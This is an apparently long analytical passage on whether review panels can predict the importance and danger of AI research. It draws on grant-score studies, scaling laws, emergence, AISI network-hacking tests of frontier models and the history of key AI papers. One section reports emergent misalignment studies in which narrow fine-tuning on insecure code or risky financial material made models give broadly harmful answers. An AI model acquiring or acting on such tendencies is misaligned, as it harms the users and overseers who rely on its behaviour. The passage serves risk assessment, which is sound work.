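The largest test of whether panels can predict importance uses NIH grants. The NIH ranks each application against others that the same panel has reviewed and gives it a percentile score, where 0 is the best. Two economists followed more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 and counted the publications, citations and patents that came from them. Grants with better scores produced more of all three. Among applicants with similar records and institutions, grants with scores one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) produced work with 15% fewer citations.

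Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in results. If you picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time. Only grants with scores of 2 or better stood out for citations. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

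Smaller studies had found similar results. Fang and colleagues cite one of 1,492 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, which found no correlation between scores and either publications or citations. Another, of more than 400 grant renewals at the institute for general medical sciences, found no correlation between scores and publications.

Range restriction helps reconcile these findings. A panel may be able to tell strong proposals from weak ones without being able to rank the strong ones. If so, a sample of only strong proposals will show almost no correlation between scores and outcomes. The economists' sample included some grants with scores worse than 40, which would have little hope of funding today. Fang and colleagues excluded those grants, and they accept that scores carry some information over the whole range.

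The two analyses also addressed different questions, which seems to matter more. In the larger sample, the average grant earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before the economists made any adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse went with 19% fewer citations, or about 54. That is roughly a tenth of the standard deviation in citations, so the correlation was about 0.1. Fang and colleagues' R-squared of 0.0078 implies almost the same correlation, 0.09. With over 100,000 grants, a correlation that small is unmistakable as an average tendency, but a panel can infer almost nothing from it about any one project.

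Both samples leave out rejected proposals, so the correlation across all proposals is probably higher. If Fang and colleagues' figure came from the top fifth of a normal distribution, the full correlation would be about 0.19, which would still leave more than 96% of the variation in citations unexplained. This estimate is rough because it assumes that scores are equally informative at every level.

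The correlation of 0.19 is far below the maximum that reviewer disagreement allows. Three reviewers with a pooled reliability of 0.61 could in principle reach a correlation of 0.78. By the same reasoning, replacing them with an unlimited number of similar reviewers would raise the correlation only to about 0.24. Disagreement lowers the correlation a little, but the bigger problem is that what reviewers agree on has little to do with later citations. A risk panel could therefore be large, careful and consistent, and still predict poorly which projects will matter.

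Machine-learning papers show a similar pattern. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* compared reviewers' scores from the 2014 NeurIPS experiment with how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Scores had no correlation with citations among the accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among the rejected papers, many of which later appeared elsewhere. The reviewers could recognise poor papers but could not pick out the best of the good ones, even though they could read the results.

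### What specialists add

The studies of NIH grants used panels' collective scores, so they could not show whether some reviewers were better than others. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) used individual scores from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder that mostly supports medical and life-science research. The data covered 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals from 2012 to 2018, including the rejected ones. The 72 reviewers had scored the proposals independently before each committee met. For the funded projects, the researchers counted publications, citations, citations relative to the field's average, and attention from news and social media through 2023.

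To measure expertise, they used a language model to compare the text of each proposal with the reviewer's publications. They counted the reviewer as an expert in the quarter of reviewer–proposal pairs where the texts were most similar. An endocrinologist, for instance, would count as an expert on a proposal about treating obese patients with early signs of diabetes, but not on one about brain disorders.

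Results exist only for funded projects, so Franzoni and colleagues used a two-stage correction for selection. The first stage estimates each proposal's chance of winning funding. The second relates scores to results among the funded projects, and includes a term, calculated from that chance, for hidden qualities that may have helped a project to win. The method needs a variable that affects the funding decision but not the research, and the researchers chose the reviewer's workload in that month, which ranged from 1 to 189 proposals. A busy reviewer may judge less carefully, but that should not affect how well the project does. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, because workloads rise when a funding call attracts many applicants, and popular calls may attract different kinds of projects.

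Across all reviewers, scores showed some sign of a weak link with citations and no clear link with the other three measures. Experts' scores, however, predicted results. Projects that an expert scored one step worse on a five-step scale went on to earn about 46% fewer citations. (The paper gives 63%, which is the change in logarithmic units.) Non-experts' scores had no reliable relation to any of the measures. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had extra influence on funding decisions, but they did not predict results any better.

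This is the best evidence that the choice of reviewers matters, although it comes from one foundation. It also suggests that an AI review panel should recruit people who work on the same kind of method as the proposal, and worry less about their eminence. But many of those people work for the companies whose projects the panel would judge, or for their competitors.

### Confident dismissals and mistaken enthusiasm

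Franzoni and colleagues also measured how far off each prediction was. They divided the scores and the results into five equal groups each, then counted the steps between a project's predicted group and its actual one. When experts gave a project the top score, they were wrong about its citations by 2.2 steps on average, compared with 2.0 for non-experts. When experts gave the worst score, they were wrong by 0.8 steps, compared with 2.1 for non-experts. The researchers concluded that experts are accurate when they are negative but prone to large errors when they are positive.

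The scores rank a project against all applicants, but the results can only rank it against other funded projects. Suppose reviewers had perfect foresight and the foundation funded the top fifth of proposals. Every funded project would have a top score, but their results would be spread evenly over the five groups, so the method would record an average error of 2.0 steps even though the reviewers had judged perfectly. The meaningful finding is that when experts were enthusiastic, they did worse than non-experts by about a fifth of a step.

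The finding about negative scores rests on only 14 expert scores in the two worst groups that went to funded projects, 6 of them in the worst group. Those projects were also unusual, since somebody must have liked them enough to overrule the expert. Nobody knows how the unfunded projects that experts disliked would have turned out.

Other evidence is mixed. The NeurIPS follow-up fits the idea that reviewers are better at spotting weak work. But Franzoni and colleagues describe an earlier study of NIH panels that found the reverse. Panel members who knew an applicant's work were better at recognising strong proposals but no better at recognising weak ones. The study of 130,000 NIH grants also found no sign that scores screened out projects whose papers attracted few citations, at least among funded projects.

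If the asymmetry is real, it would be fairly good news for a panel looking for danger. The panel could let through projects that specialists dismissed as unimportant with some confidence, and look more closely at those they expected to matter a great deal. It would miss few important projects. The main drawback would be that many of the specialists' warnings would be false, so harmless projects would have to wait for a second look.

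The pattern may not carry over to reviews of risk. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may overrate their own field, favour proposals that match their expectations, or deliberately promote work in their area. In a risk review, exaggerating a field's importance would bring it restrictions instead of money. The same specialists might then play down their colleagues' work, making their low ratings less trustworthy than their high ones. Grant reviewers also give low scores for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as an unrealistic budget, even though someone else could make an idea from a badly planned project work.

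### Novel proposals and rare successes

A reviewer looking for dangerous research should care most about projects with a small chance of a very large effect, many of which will be unusual. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, experts were slightly more generous than other reviewers. The foundation's staff chose who reviewed what, which might explain the difference. Franzoni and colleagues also tested for a preference for novelty, measured by unusual combinations of cited work, and found that the experts did not generally favour it.

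If reviewers on a risk panel penalize novelty, the effect depends on why they do it. If they doubt that new ideas will work, they will underestimate the chance that a novel project leads to danger. If they distrust what they don't know, they might flag novel projects too often. Reviewers don't always penalize novelty, though. In Si and colleagues' experiment, AI-written ideas scored higher than human ones both for novelty and overall, but they lost that lead once researchers carried out the ideas.

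Panels do seem to have some ability to recognise extreme successes. A few NIH grants in the economists' data earned thousands of citations, which raised the average to 291, while the median was 116. A score one standard deviation worse went with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year, a steeper drop than for citations in general. Grants with near-perfect scores, close to 0, each produced about 0.05 more such papers than grants with scores near 10. That difference is large relative to the average of about 0.05 per grant, but the numbers are so small that most grants with near-perfect scores produced none.

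The gap between relative and absolute success would matter for screening. If the correlation between scores and outcomes is 0.19, as estimated across all proposals, and both are normally distributed, a panel that flagged the top-scoring 10% of projects would catch about 22% of those that end up in the top 1%. That is roughly twice as many as it would catch by flagging at random, but only about 2% of the flagged projects would be in the top 1%. The tail results from the NIH suggest that a real panel might do somewhat better, although they cover only funded grants, and the most unconventional proposals may never have been funded.

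*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* tested whether disagreement among reviewers could be a sign of a risky idea with a large payoff. It found no association between disagreement and later citations in 227 funded applications, from 2,063 submitted, most of which about ten reviewers had scored. The test was not very strong, because the funder had averaged the reviewers' scores and funded only 11% of applications, so a project that half the panel loved and half hated would rarely have won a grant. A risk panel could look at projects with one very high danger score as well as projects with a high average, but there is little evidence yet that this would find more of the important ones.

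### Whether citations measure importance

Almost all of these studies use publications and citations to measure how well reviewers predict. Citations depend on the size and habits of a field, on fashion and on the author's fame, and a paper may be cited often because it is useful background. Fang and colleagues note that the number of citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004. Since the NIH also became more selective, newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations, which could create a correlation even if the reviewers' judgment had no predictive value. Grants with poor scores also often had their budgets cut, which may have led to fewer results.

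Using several measures does not entirely solve the problem. Franzoni and colleagues found the same pattern with all four of their measures, but the four were highly correlated with one another (0.88 to 0.97). Each measure is a sum over a project's publications, so a project with many papers tends to score well on all of them. Erosheva and colleagues point out that there is no accepted gold standard for the quality of grant review.

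If citations are a noisy measure of importance, and the noise is unrelated to peer reviewers' scores, then reviewers predict importance better than the estimated correlation of 0.19 between their scores and citations suggests. For example, if the correlation between citations and importance were only 0.5, the correlation between scores and importance would be 0.38. That would be a useful skill, but it would still leave about 86% of the variation in importance unexplained.

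The measured correlation could instead exaggerate reviewers' ability to recognise importance, because reviewers and the people who later cite a paper often belong to the same field and share its tastes. A proposal on a fashionable topic may get both a good score and many citations without mattering much to anybody else.

For a risk panel, AI research matters if it is used in capable systems, and citations are a poor measure of that. A survey or a benchmark can collect thousands of citations without making any model more capable. A company that finds a change to a training method that makes a leading model much cheaper to train may never publish it, leaving no paper to cite. Measuring how well reviewers predict this kind of importance would require knowing which techniques the leading developers use and where those techniques came from, and the developers keep much of that secret.

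## Why general abilities are hard to read from a proposal

A method that works and is widely adopted may still help only with the tasks its inventors had in mind. To judge whether it will help with other tasks too, a reviewer has to predict a future model's abilities from the text of a proposal. This is difficult because many AI proposals hardly mention abilities and instead describe a change to how a model learns, such as a new way of adjusting its weights or a cleaner set of training text.

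A new method affects a model's abilities through several steps. It changes how efficiently training uses computing power. That efficiency, along with the amount of computing power and data, determines the model's training error, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A lower error makes the model better at some tasks but may not help with others. Researchers can predict training error fairly well for a method they have already measured, but they are much worse at predicting how a new method will behave in a large model or which tasks will benefit from a lower error.

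### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to finished training runs, for how training error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in the usual letters is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would still have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the runs.

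The computing needed for training, C, is proportional to N times D. If a developer divides a budget between the two in the best way, the formula reduces to

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ / (α + β)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a scaling exponent γ of 0.093 for small transformers. Ten times as much computing then removes about 19% of the avoidable error, since 10^(−0.093) is about 0.81. Halving the error takes about 1,700 times as much.

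Scaling laws, which are formulas relating a language model's error to the computing used to train it, have held over many orders of magnitude of computing. A company that plans to repeat a known training method with ten times the computing can roughly predict the error. But a law fitted to one method doesn't carry over to another, because a new method may change the constants, and somebody has to train models to find the new ones.

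Researchers can train small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and Lourie and colleagues tested how far those predictions can be trusted. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. The results depended on how many combinations of training settings the team tried for each model size. These settings are chosen before training and include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. With 4 combinations, the team could see no law. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Even careful fits held up over only about a tenfold increase in model size. Beyond that, fits to different samples of runs gave very different predictions because their estimates of E, the loss that would remain however large the model became, varied widely.

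Lourie and colleagues also retested where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a workable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on moving them. Extrapolating from the new experiments, the original placement would perform better at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own E, but would remain worse if both had the same E. The researchers favour the newer placement because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they could measure. Even with hundreds of finished runs, the ranking in very large models depended on an assumption about E, and a reviewer with only a proposal has no runs to work from.

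### Methods whose gains depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute-equivalent gain of new methods at different scales. This is the factor by which a method cuts the computing needed to reach a given error. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had estimated that better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important inventions from those years in small models, they could account for a factor of less than 10.

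Their explanation is that a few methods help large models much more than small ones. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of about 77 for the computing budgets of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352 for those of 2023, even for an early version of the transformer. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer with a factor of 7.2, but on this evidence no single factor is right because the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured.

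A small difference in γ is enough to produce this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.08 for an old method and 0.10 for a new one. Setting the two errors equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.08/0.10), or C^0.2. If the two methods tie in a pilot experiment, the new one will be about 16 times as efficient with a million times as much computing, because 10^(6 × 0.2) ≈ 16. If the new method needed twice as much computing as the old one in the pilot, it would still end up about 8 times as efficient. A reviewer who saw only the pilot would have no reason to worry in either case. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods might make small models worse and large models better.

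Small experiments have already misled the field about how to train large models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of data, and as a result developers trained early large language models on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models. Over the range that Kaplan's team tested, the two methods are about equally efficient, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the newer one cuts the computing needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

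All these large-scale figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, where the biggest model had 29 million parameters. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM. The earlier study had looked for changes in the exponents and found their contribution negligible. Gundlach and colleagues reach a total factor of only 3,360, which falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Still, the transformer and the newer training recipe together make up 88% of their total on a logarithmic scale, and would make up more than half of it even if the measured difference in exponents were off by 25% in either direction.

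*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains have favoured large models, but suggests this may be partly because developers had growing budgets and looked for methods that suited large budgets. If so, a team with little computing power might still find a method that greatly improves small models.

The value of a method also depends on which others a developer already uses. The separate gains of the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured combined factor was 7.9. A panel that relied on each proposal's claimed gain would have overestimated their joint effect almost threefold. Other methods may reinforce each other. Better planning, for instance, is presumably more useful in a model that has tools to carry out its plans.

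### From training error to abilities

Even with a perfect forecast of training error, a reviewer would still have to guess which tasks a model could do. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same error have about the same abilities, whatever their size or design. A more efficient design therefore produces the abilities that a bigger budget would have, but at a lower cost. Those abilities are harder to identify in advance. Another study they cite found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. On other tasks, performance may stay flat and then jump, get worse as models grow, or fall before it rises.

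The jumps are known as emergence, which means that larger models show an ability that smaller ones did not measurably have. Wei and colleagues popularised the idea in 2022. Their definition, which *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes, adds that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised programming tasks as examples. Small models score no better than chance on these tasks, but scores rise quickly beyond a certain model size.

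In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from the way researchers score the tests. For example, suppose a model must get all n steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is q^n.

| Success per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.01% |
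| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a task that requires 20 correct steps in a row rises from 12% to 82%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement is only nine percentage points and might look routine. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly on a test that counts only completed tasks, but improves steadily on one that counts correct steps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent jumps disappeared when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with smoother ones.

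That makes forecasting easier in principle, because researchers can track the smoother score in small models. But the harm depends on the all-or-nothing score, where the jump appears. An attacker who completes only 19 of the 20 steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. To use the smoother score, a reviewer would also have to know in advance what the steps are and how reliable the model must be at each.

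This calculation applies only if one failure ends the attempt. If the model can detect a failure and retry the step once, its chance of completing the step rises from 90% to 99% (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), and its chance of completing the 20-step task again rises from 12% to 82%. A proposal to help models catch their own mistakes could therefore make a long cyberattack practical, even though it may sound like routine work on reliability.

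The dispute over emergence is narrower than it was in 2023, but it isn't over. Researchers have since tried to predict emergent abilities by fine-tuning smaller models (training them further on a particular task) and by fitting trends across existing models. According to Lourie and colleagues, well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also treats the suddenness of new abilities as an open question, while noting that models have improved predictably with computing and data for six years. That overall trend is useful for planning, but it gives a reviewer little information about any particular dangerous ability.

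### A jump between model generations

AISI's network tests show how abruptly one ability can improve. AISI first reported a model completing the easier network, The Last Ones, in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never broke into the harder network, Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of the runs it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, always broke in. Constantin reported that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

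Graded tests show a less abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares how well GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier. The older model's successes show that it already had part of the skill. Greater reliability at each step may explain both these partial gains and the change from no successes to complete success on a long attack, but the tests don't measure success per step.

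Some of the jump may also come from the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger allowance of text or different prompts. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and the setup error effectively gave the models a foothold inside it. The test showed that the models could find their way through a hardened network, but not whether they could get in from outside or avoid detection.

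Even versions of a model with the same name can differ greatly in ability. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, another simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A reviewer who approved the project based on the early version's results would have missed this improvement.

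### Evidence for gradual growth

Hacking may be unusual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 ratings of work by 41 language models on over 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Raters with experience in the relevant jobs judged whether a manager would accept the work without edits. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and the researchers found little sign of models suddenly becoming able to do long tasks.

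Multiplying the success rates of individual steps predicts these results badly. If a task that took ten times as long had ten times as many steps, a model that succeeded on 60% of the shorter tasks would succeed on only 0.6% of the longer ones (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006), but the fitted curve gives about 53%. Either a single mistake doesn't ruin most of this work (a marketing plan with one weak paragraph is still usable), or the models often correct their mistakes.

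This is good evidence against sudden, across-the-board leaps in office work, but it doesn't rule out jumps on particular tasks. If thousands of tasks each flipped from failure to success at a different time, the average would still rise smoothly. The sample also left out tasks if GPT-4, which screened them, judged that AI would save less than 10% of a worker's time. Success rates clearly fell as tasks got longer in only about half of the job families. Mertens and colleagues note that earlier studies of software and research tasks found a much steeper decline, and breaking into a network seems more like those tasks than like most office work.

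*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, also predicts that most capabilities will emerge less dramatically and less evenly than those in cyber. Whole cyberattacks can take place online, and training favours skills such as programming whose results are easy to check, but much of the work in biology is physical. In one experiment, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that using models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure.

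Reviewers could reasonably worry most about sudden jumps in capability from proposals that improve how well models carry out long sequences of checkable steps on a computer. If causing harm also requires materials and laboratory skill, a sudden improvement in what a model can write may not increase what its users can do by as much. The same model could help an expert who already has a laboratory more, because that person faces fewer of these obstacles.

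### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions about topics other than programming. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, is a change in a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. It still matters for prospective review because a capable system can cause harm through its own actions as well as through misuse.

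Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial material raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, even when the training adjusts only a very small add-on to the model.

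The outcome can depend on details that a reviewer might overlook. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, and these models showed little of the broad misalignment. Two proposals could therefore list identical code samples and produce models that behave very differently. Before the experiment, a reviewer would have had little reason to think the framing mattered.

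The persona study offers one explanation. It found that a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, underlies the broad misalignment. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without that fine-tuning raised the share to as much as 45.4%. The study also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse.

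*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason narrow training can have broad effects as still contested. It also reports that the usual scores change substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and that they can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The exact percentages therefore deserve less trust than the basic finding that these broad effects can occur.

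Those effects may be predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A review panel could in principle make such a measurement before approving a project, but it would need access to the starting model and would have to know which questions to ask.

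### The missing facts that would help most

When a project changes the training method but not the data, the most useful missing fact that a panel could realistically obtain is probably the computing budget of the largest developer likely to adopt the method. That budget may be far bigger than the proposer's. A university team could test a method on a single machine, find a modest gain and not know how the method would affect a company's next flagship model.

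The panel could also ask for pilot results at two or three well-separated model sizes, which would begin to show whether the gain grows with size. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one training run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, so even a small laboratory could provide a fair amount of evidence. The panel would still have to allow for large errors when extrapolating to leading models.

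Knowing the budget helps much less when a project changes the training data. Models with the same training error may then have different abilities, and Lourie and colleagues concede that small experiments are then limited in how well they can predict results at large scale. The panel would want to know what the data contain, how the examples are framed and which model the team will start from. It would probably also need to test the trained model, since no description of the data is likely to be enough.

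The hardest information to get is what people will combine with the finished work. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, lists several things that improve performance without larger models, including tools, document retrieval and agentic scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps). Performance also depends on how much users spend. The AI Security Institute allowed models up to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, on its earlier simulated networks and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more, especially for recent models. A proposer can describe today's tools and budgets, but the dangerous combination may depend on something another team hasn't invented yet.

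## How reviewers received the work behind modern AI

One way to learn what reviewers can foresee is to check how experts originally judged research that later proved very important. Researchers have traced breakthroughs to their origins since the 1960s, mostly to settle whether governments should pay for research with no practical aim. Three of the best-known studies reached very different answers, largely because their teams used different tracing methods.

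### Tracing breakthroughs backwards

The US Department of Defense's *Project Hindsight* (1969) examined 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of military equipment. Teams of specialists compared each one with an older system that had done roughly the same job. They identified science and technology that the older system lacked and traced it to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They found 710 events, of which 91% were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, about two events, came from undirected research, in which scientists try to extend knowledge without an assigned problem.

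Scientists attacked Project Hindsight well before its final report came out, as Physics Today reported in *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*. The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected research, then paid for a study of its own, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. About 70% of the key events behind them were research with no practical mission, and that research peaked 20 to 30 years before each innovation.

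In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of ten leading advances in heart and lung medicine. They judged 529 articles essential to those advances, and 41% of the articles described work that had no clinical aim at the time. People were still arguing about their method decades later. In 2010, Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal research, published *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”*, a reply to one critic.

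Part of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. The Hindsight teams ignored everything before the end of the Second World War, while the TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. By their count, 70% of the undirected events had happened by 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones, so a short window mostly excludes undirected research. But the window can't explain the whole gap. If about 20% of the TRACES events were mission-oriented research and 10% were development, dropping everything older than 20 years would lower the undirected share of events from 70% to about 48%, still far above Hindsight's 0.3%.

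The rest probably comes from what each team chose to study and count. The Hindsight teams counted only what was new since the previous system, so they left out the physics that both systems relied on. They mostly studied better versions of existing kinds of equipment, whereas the pill and the video recorder were new kinds of product. They also gave every event equal weight, even the transistor, which was one of the few that came from basic science. Comroe and Dripps classified each article by its authors' stated aims, and treated it as clinical if the authors had shown even a passing interest in a disease.

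Even in the Hindsight study, the one least favourable to undirected research, a reviewer would have had to look many years ahead to foresee how research would be used. The Hindsight teams found that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon system, and that some undirected research took 20 years or more.

All three studies started from breakthroughs and estimated how much of the research behind them was undirected. A reviewer needs to know how likely an undirected project is to lead to a breakthrough, which none of the studies estimates. In a hypothetical field with 1,000 undirected projects and 100 directed ones, a breakthrough might draw on seven undirected projects and three directed ones. Undirected projects would then make up 70% of the projects behind the breakthrough, but each would have had only a 0.7% chance of contributing, compared with 3% for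 each directed project.

### Five papers and their reviewers

The record for AI is better in one respect, because NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) has posted the reviews of papers it accepted in several of the relevant years. Anyone can read what the reviewers wrote before it was known what the work would lead to. The reviewers had finished papers with results. The conference asked them to judge quality, originality and significance, and in most of these years it did not ask about danger.

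A proposal for the 2012 image-recognition network would have been unfashionable. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, took a kind of many-layered neural network that researchers had studied since the 1980s and trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics cards. No reviews of their paper are public, but in 2017 they republished *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* with a prologue about what their peers had believed. They recall that most vision researchers thought people had to design vision systems by hand, and that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. Their account deserves some caution because their own approach succeeded and the rejected paper was not theirs.

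The doubters had evidence on their side. Krizhevsky and colleagues concede that networks with many layers had been a disappointment in the 1980s, and that many researchers decided they were too difficult to train. Those networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power. Wang and colleagues found that records of past experiments greatly improve predictions about ordinary machine-learning work, but in this case such records would have supported the wrong prediction.

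The network won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (An error meant that the right label was not among the system's five best guesses.) Vision researchers were impressed but argued about whether the success would extend to other tasks, such as finding objects within a picture. Within a year or two, adapted versions of the network were doing that too. The paper itself contained a sign of further progress, but one that the three could give only after running their experiments. They wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics chips).

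In 2013, word2vec would have looked like a modest efficiency project. It turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. Its main advantage was that it needed little computation to do this. Tomas Mikolov, who led the work at Google, recalled in an announcement from CIIRC, a Czech research institute, that the first international ICLR conference rejected the original paper. The rejection was milder than it sounds, since a bibliography lists *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) as a poster at an ICLR workshop that year.

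NIPS accepted the follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, and its reviews are public. All three reviewers found something to like, and one wrote that the faster training alone justified the paper. Another called the improvements somewhat ad hoc, and the third described them as "incremental extensions" that were not very original. The reviewers noticed that adding and subtracting the numbers that represent words gives meaningful results (king minus man plus woman comes out near queen), the feature that later made word2vec famous. One found it puzzling that this worked at all.

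Word vectors became a standard part of language software, and the follow-up paper has more than 40,000 citations. Mikolov believes that large language models would have come more slowly without this work, though he may be biased about his own invention. The strongest sign of its importance at the time was in a seemingly minor dispute with reviewers. Two of them complained that the comparison with older methods was unfair because Mikolov's team had used a much larger training set, as much as 30 times larger according to one of them. The team replied that the larger training set was the point, because their method was fast enough to learn from much more text.

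A proposal for the transformer would have been about translation. In *Attention is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented a network built on attention, a mechanism that lets a model weigh how relevant each word in a passage is to every other. They tested it on translating English into German and French, and stressed that it took much less time to train than older designs. Those designs read a sentence one word at a time, while the transformer could process all the words at once.

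Of the cases here, a reviewer came closest to a good forecast in the NIPS reviews of *Attention is All you Need* (2017). The first reviewer, who had spent a lot of time rebuilding the system from its code, predicted a significant impact on language processing "almost instantly" and reported that many people were already trying to reproduce the results. The second wanted to see how the model did on long sentences. The third wrote a short, favourable summary of a translation system. Their comments were right about the work they covered, but none of them mentioned pictures, computer programs or anything else outside language, and the transformer now underlies AI systems that handle all of these. The visible signs of this wider potential were that the transformer removed a bottleneck in training and did well at a second task the team had tried, parsing (working out the grammar of a sentence).

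Training from human feedback began with video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a system playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A second model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the score that the system was trained to increase. People had to judge only about 0.1% of what the system did.

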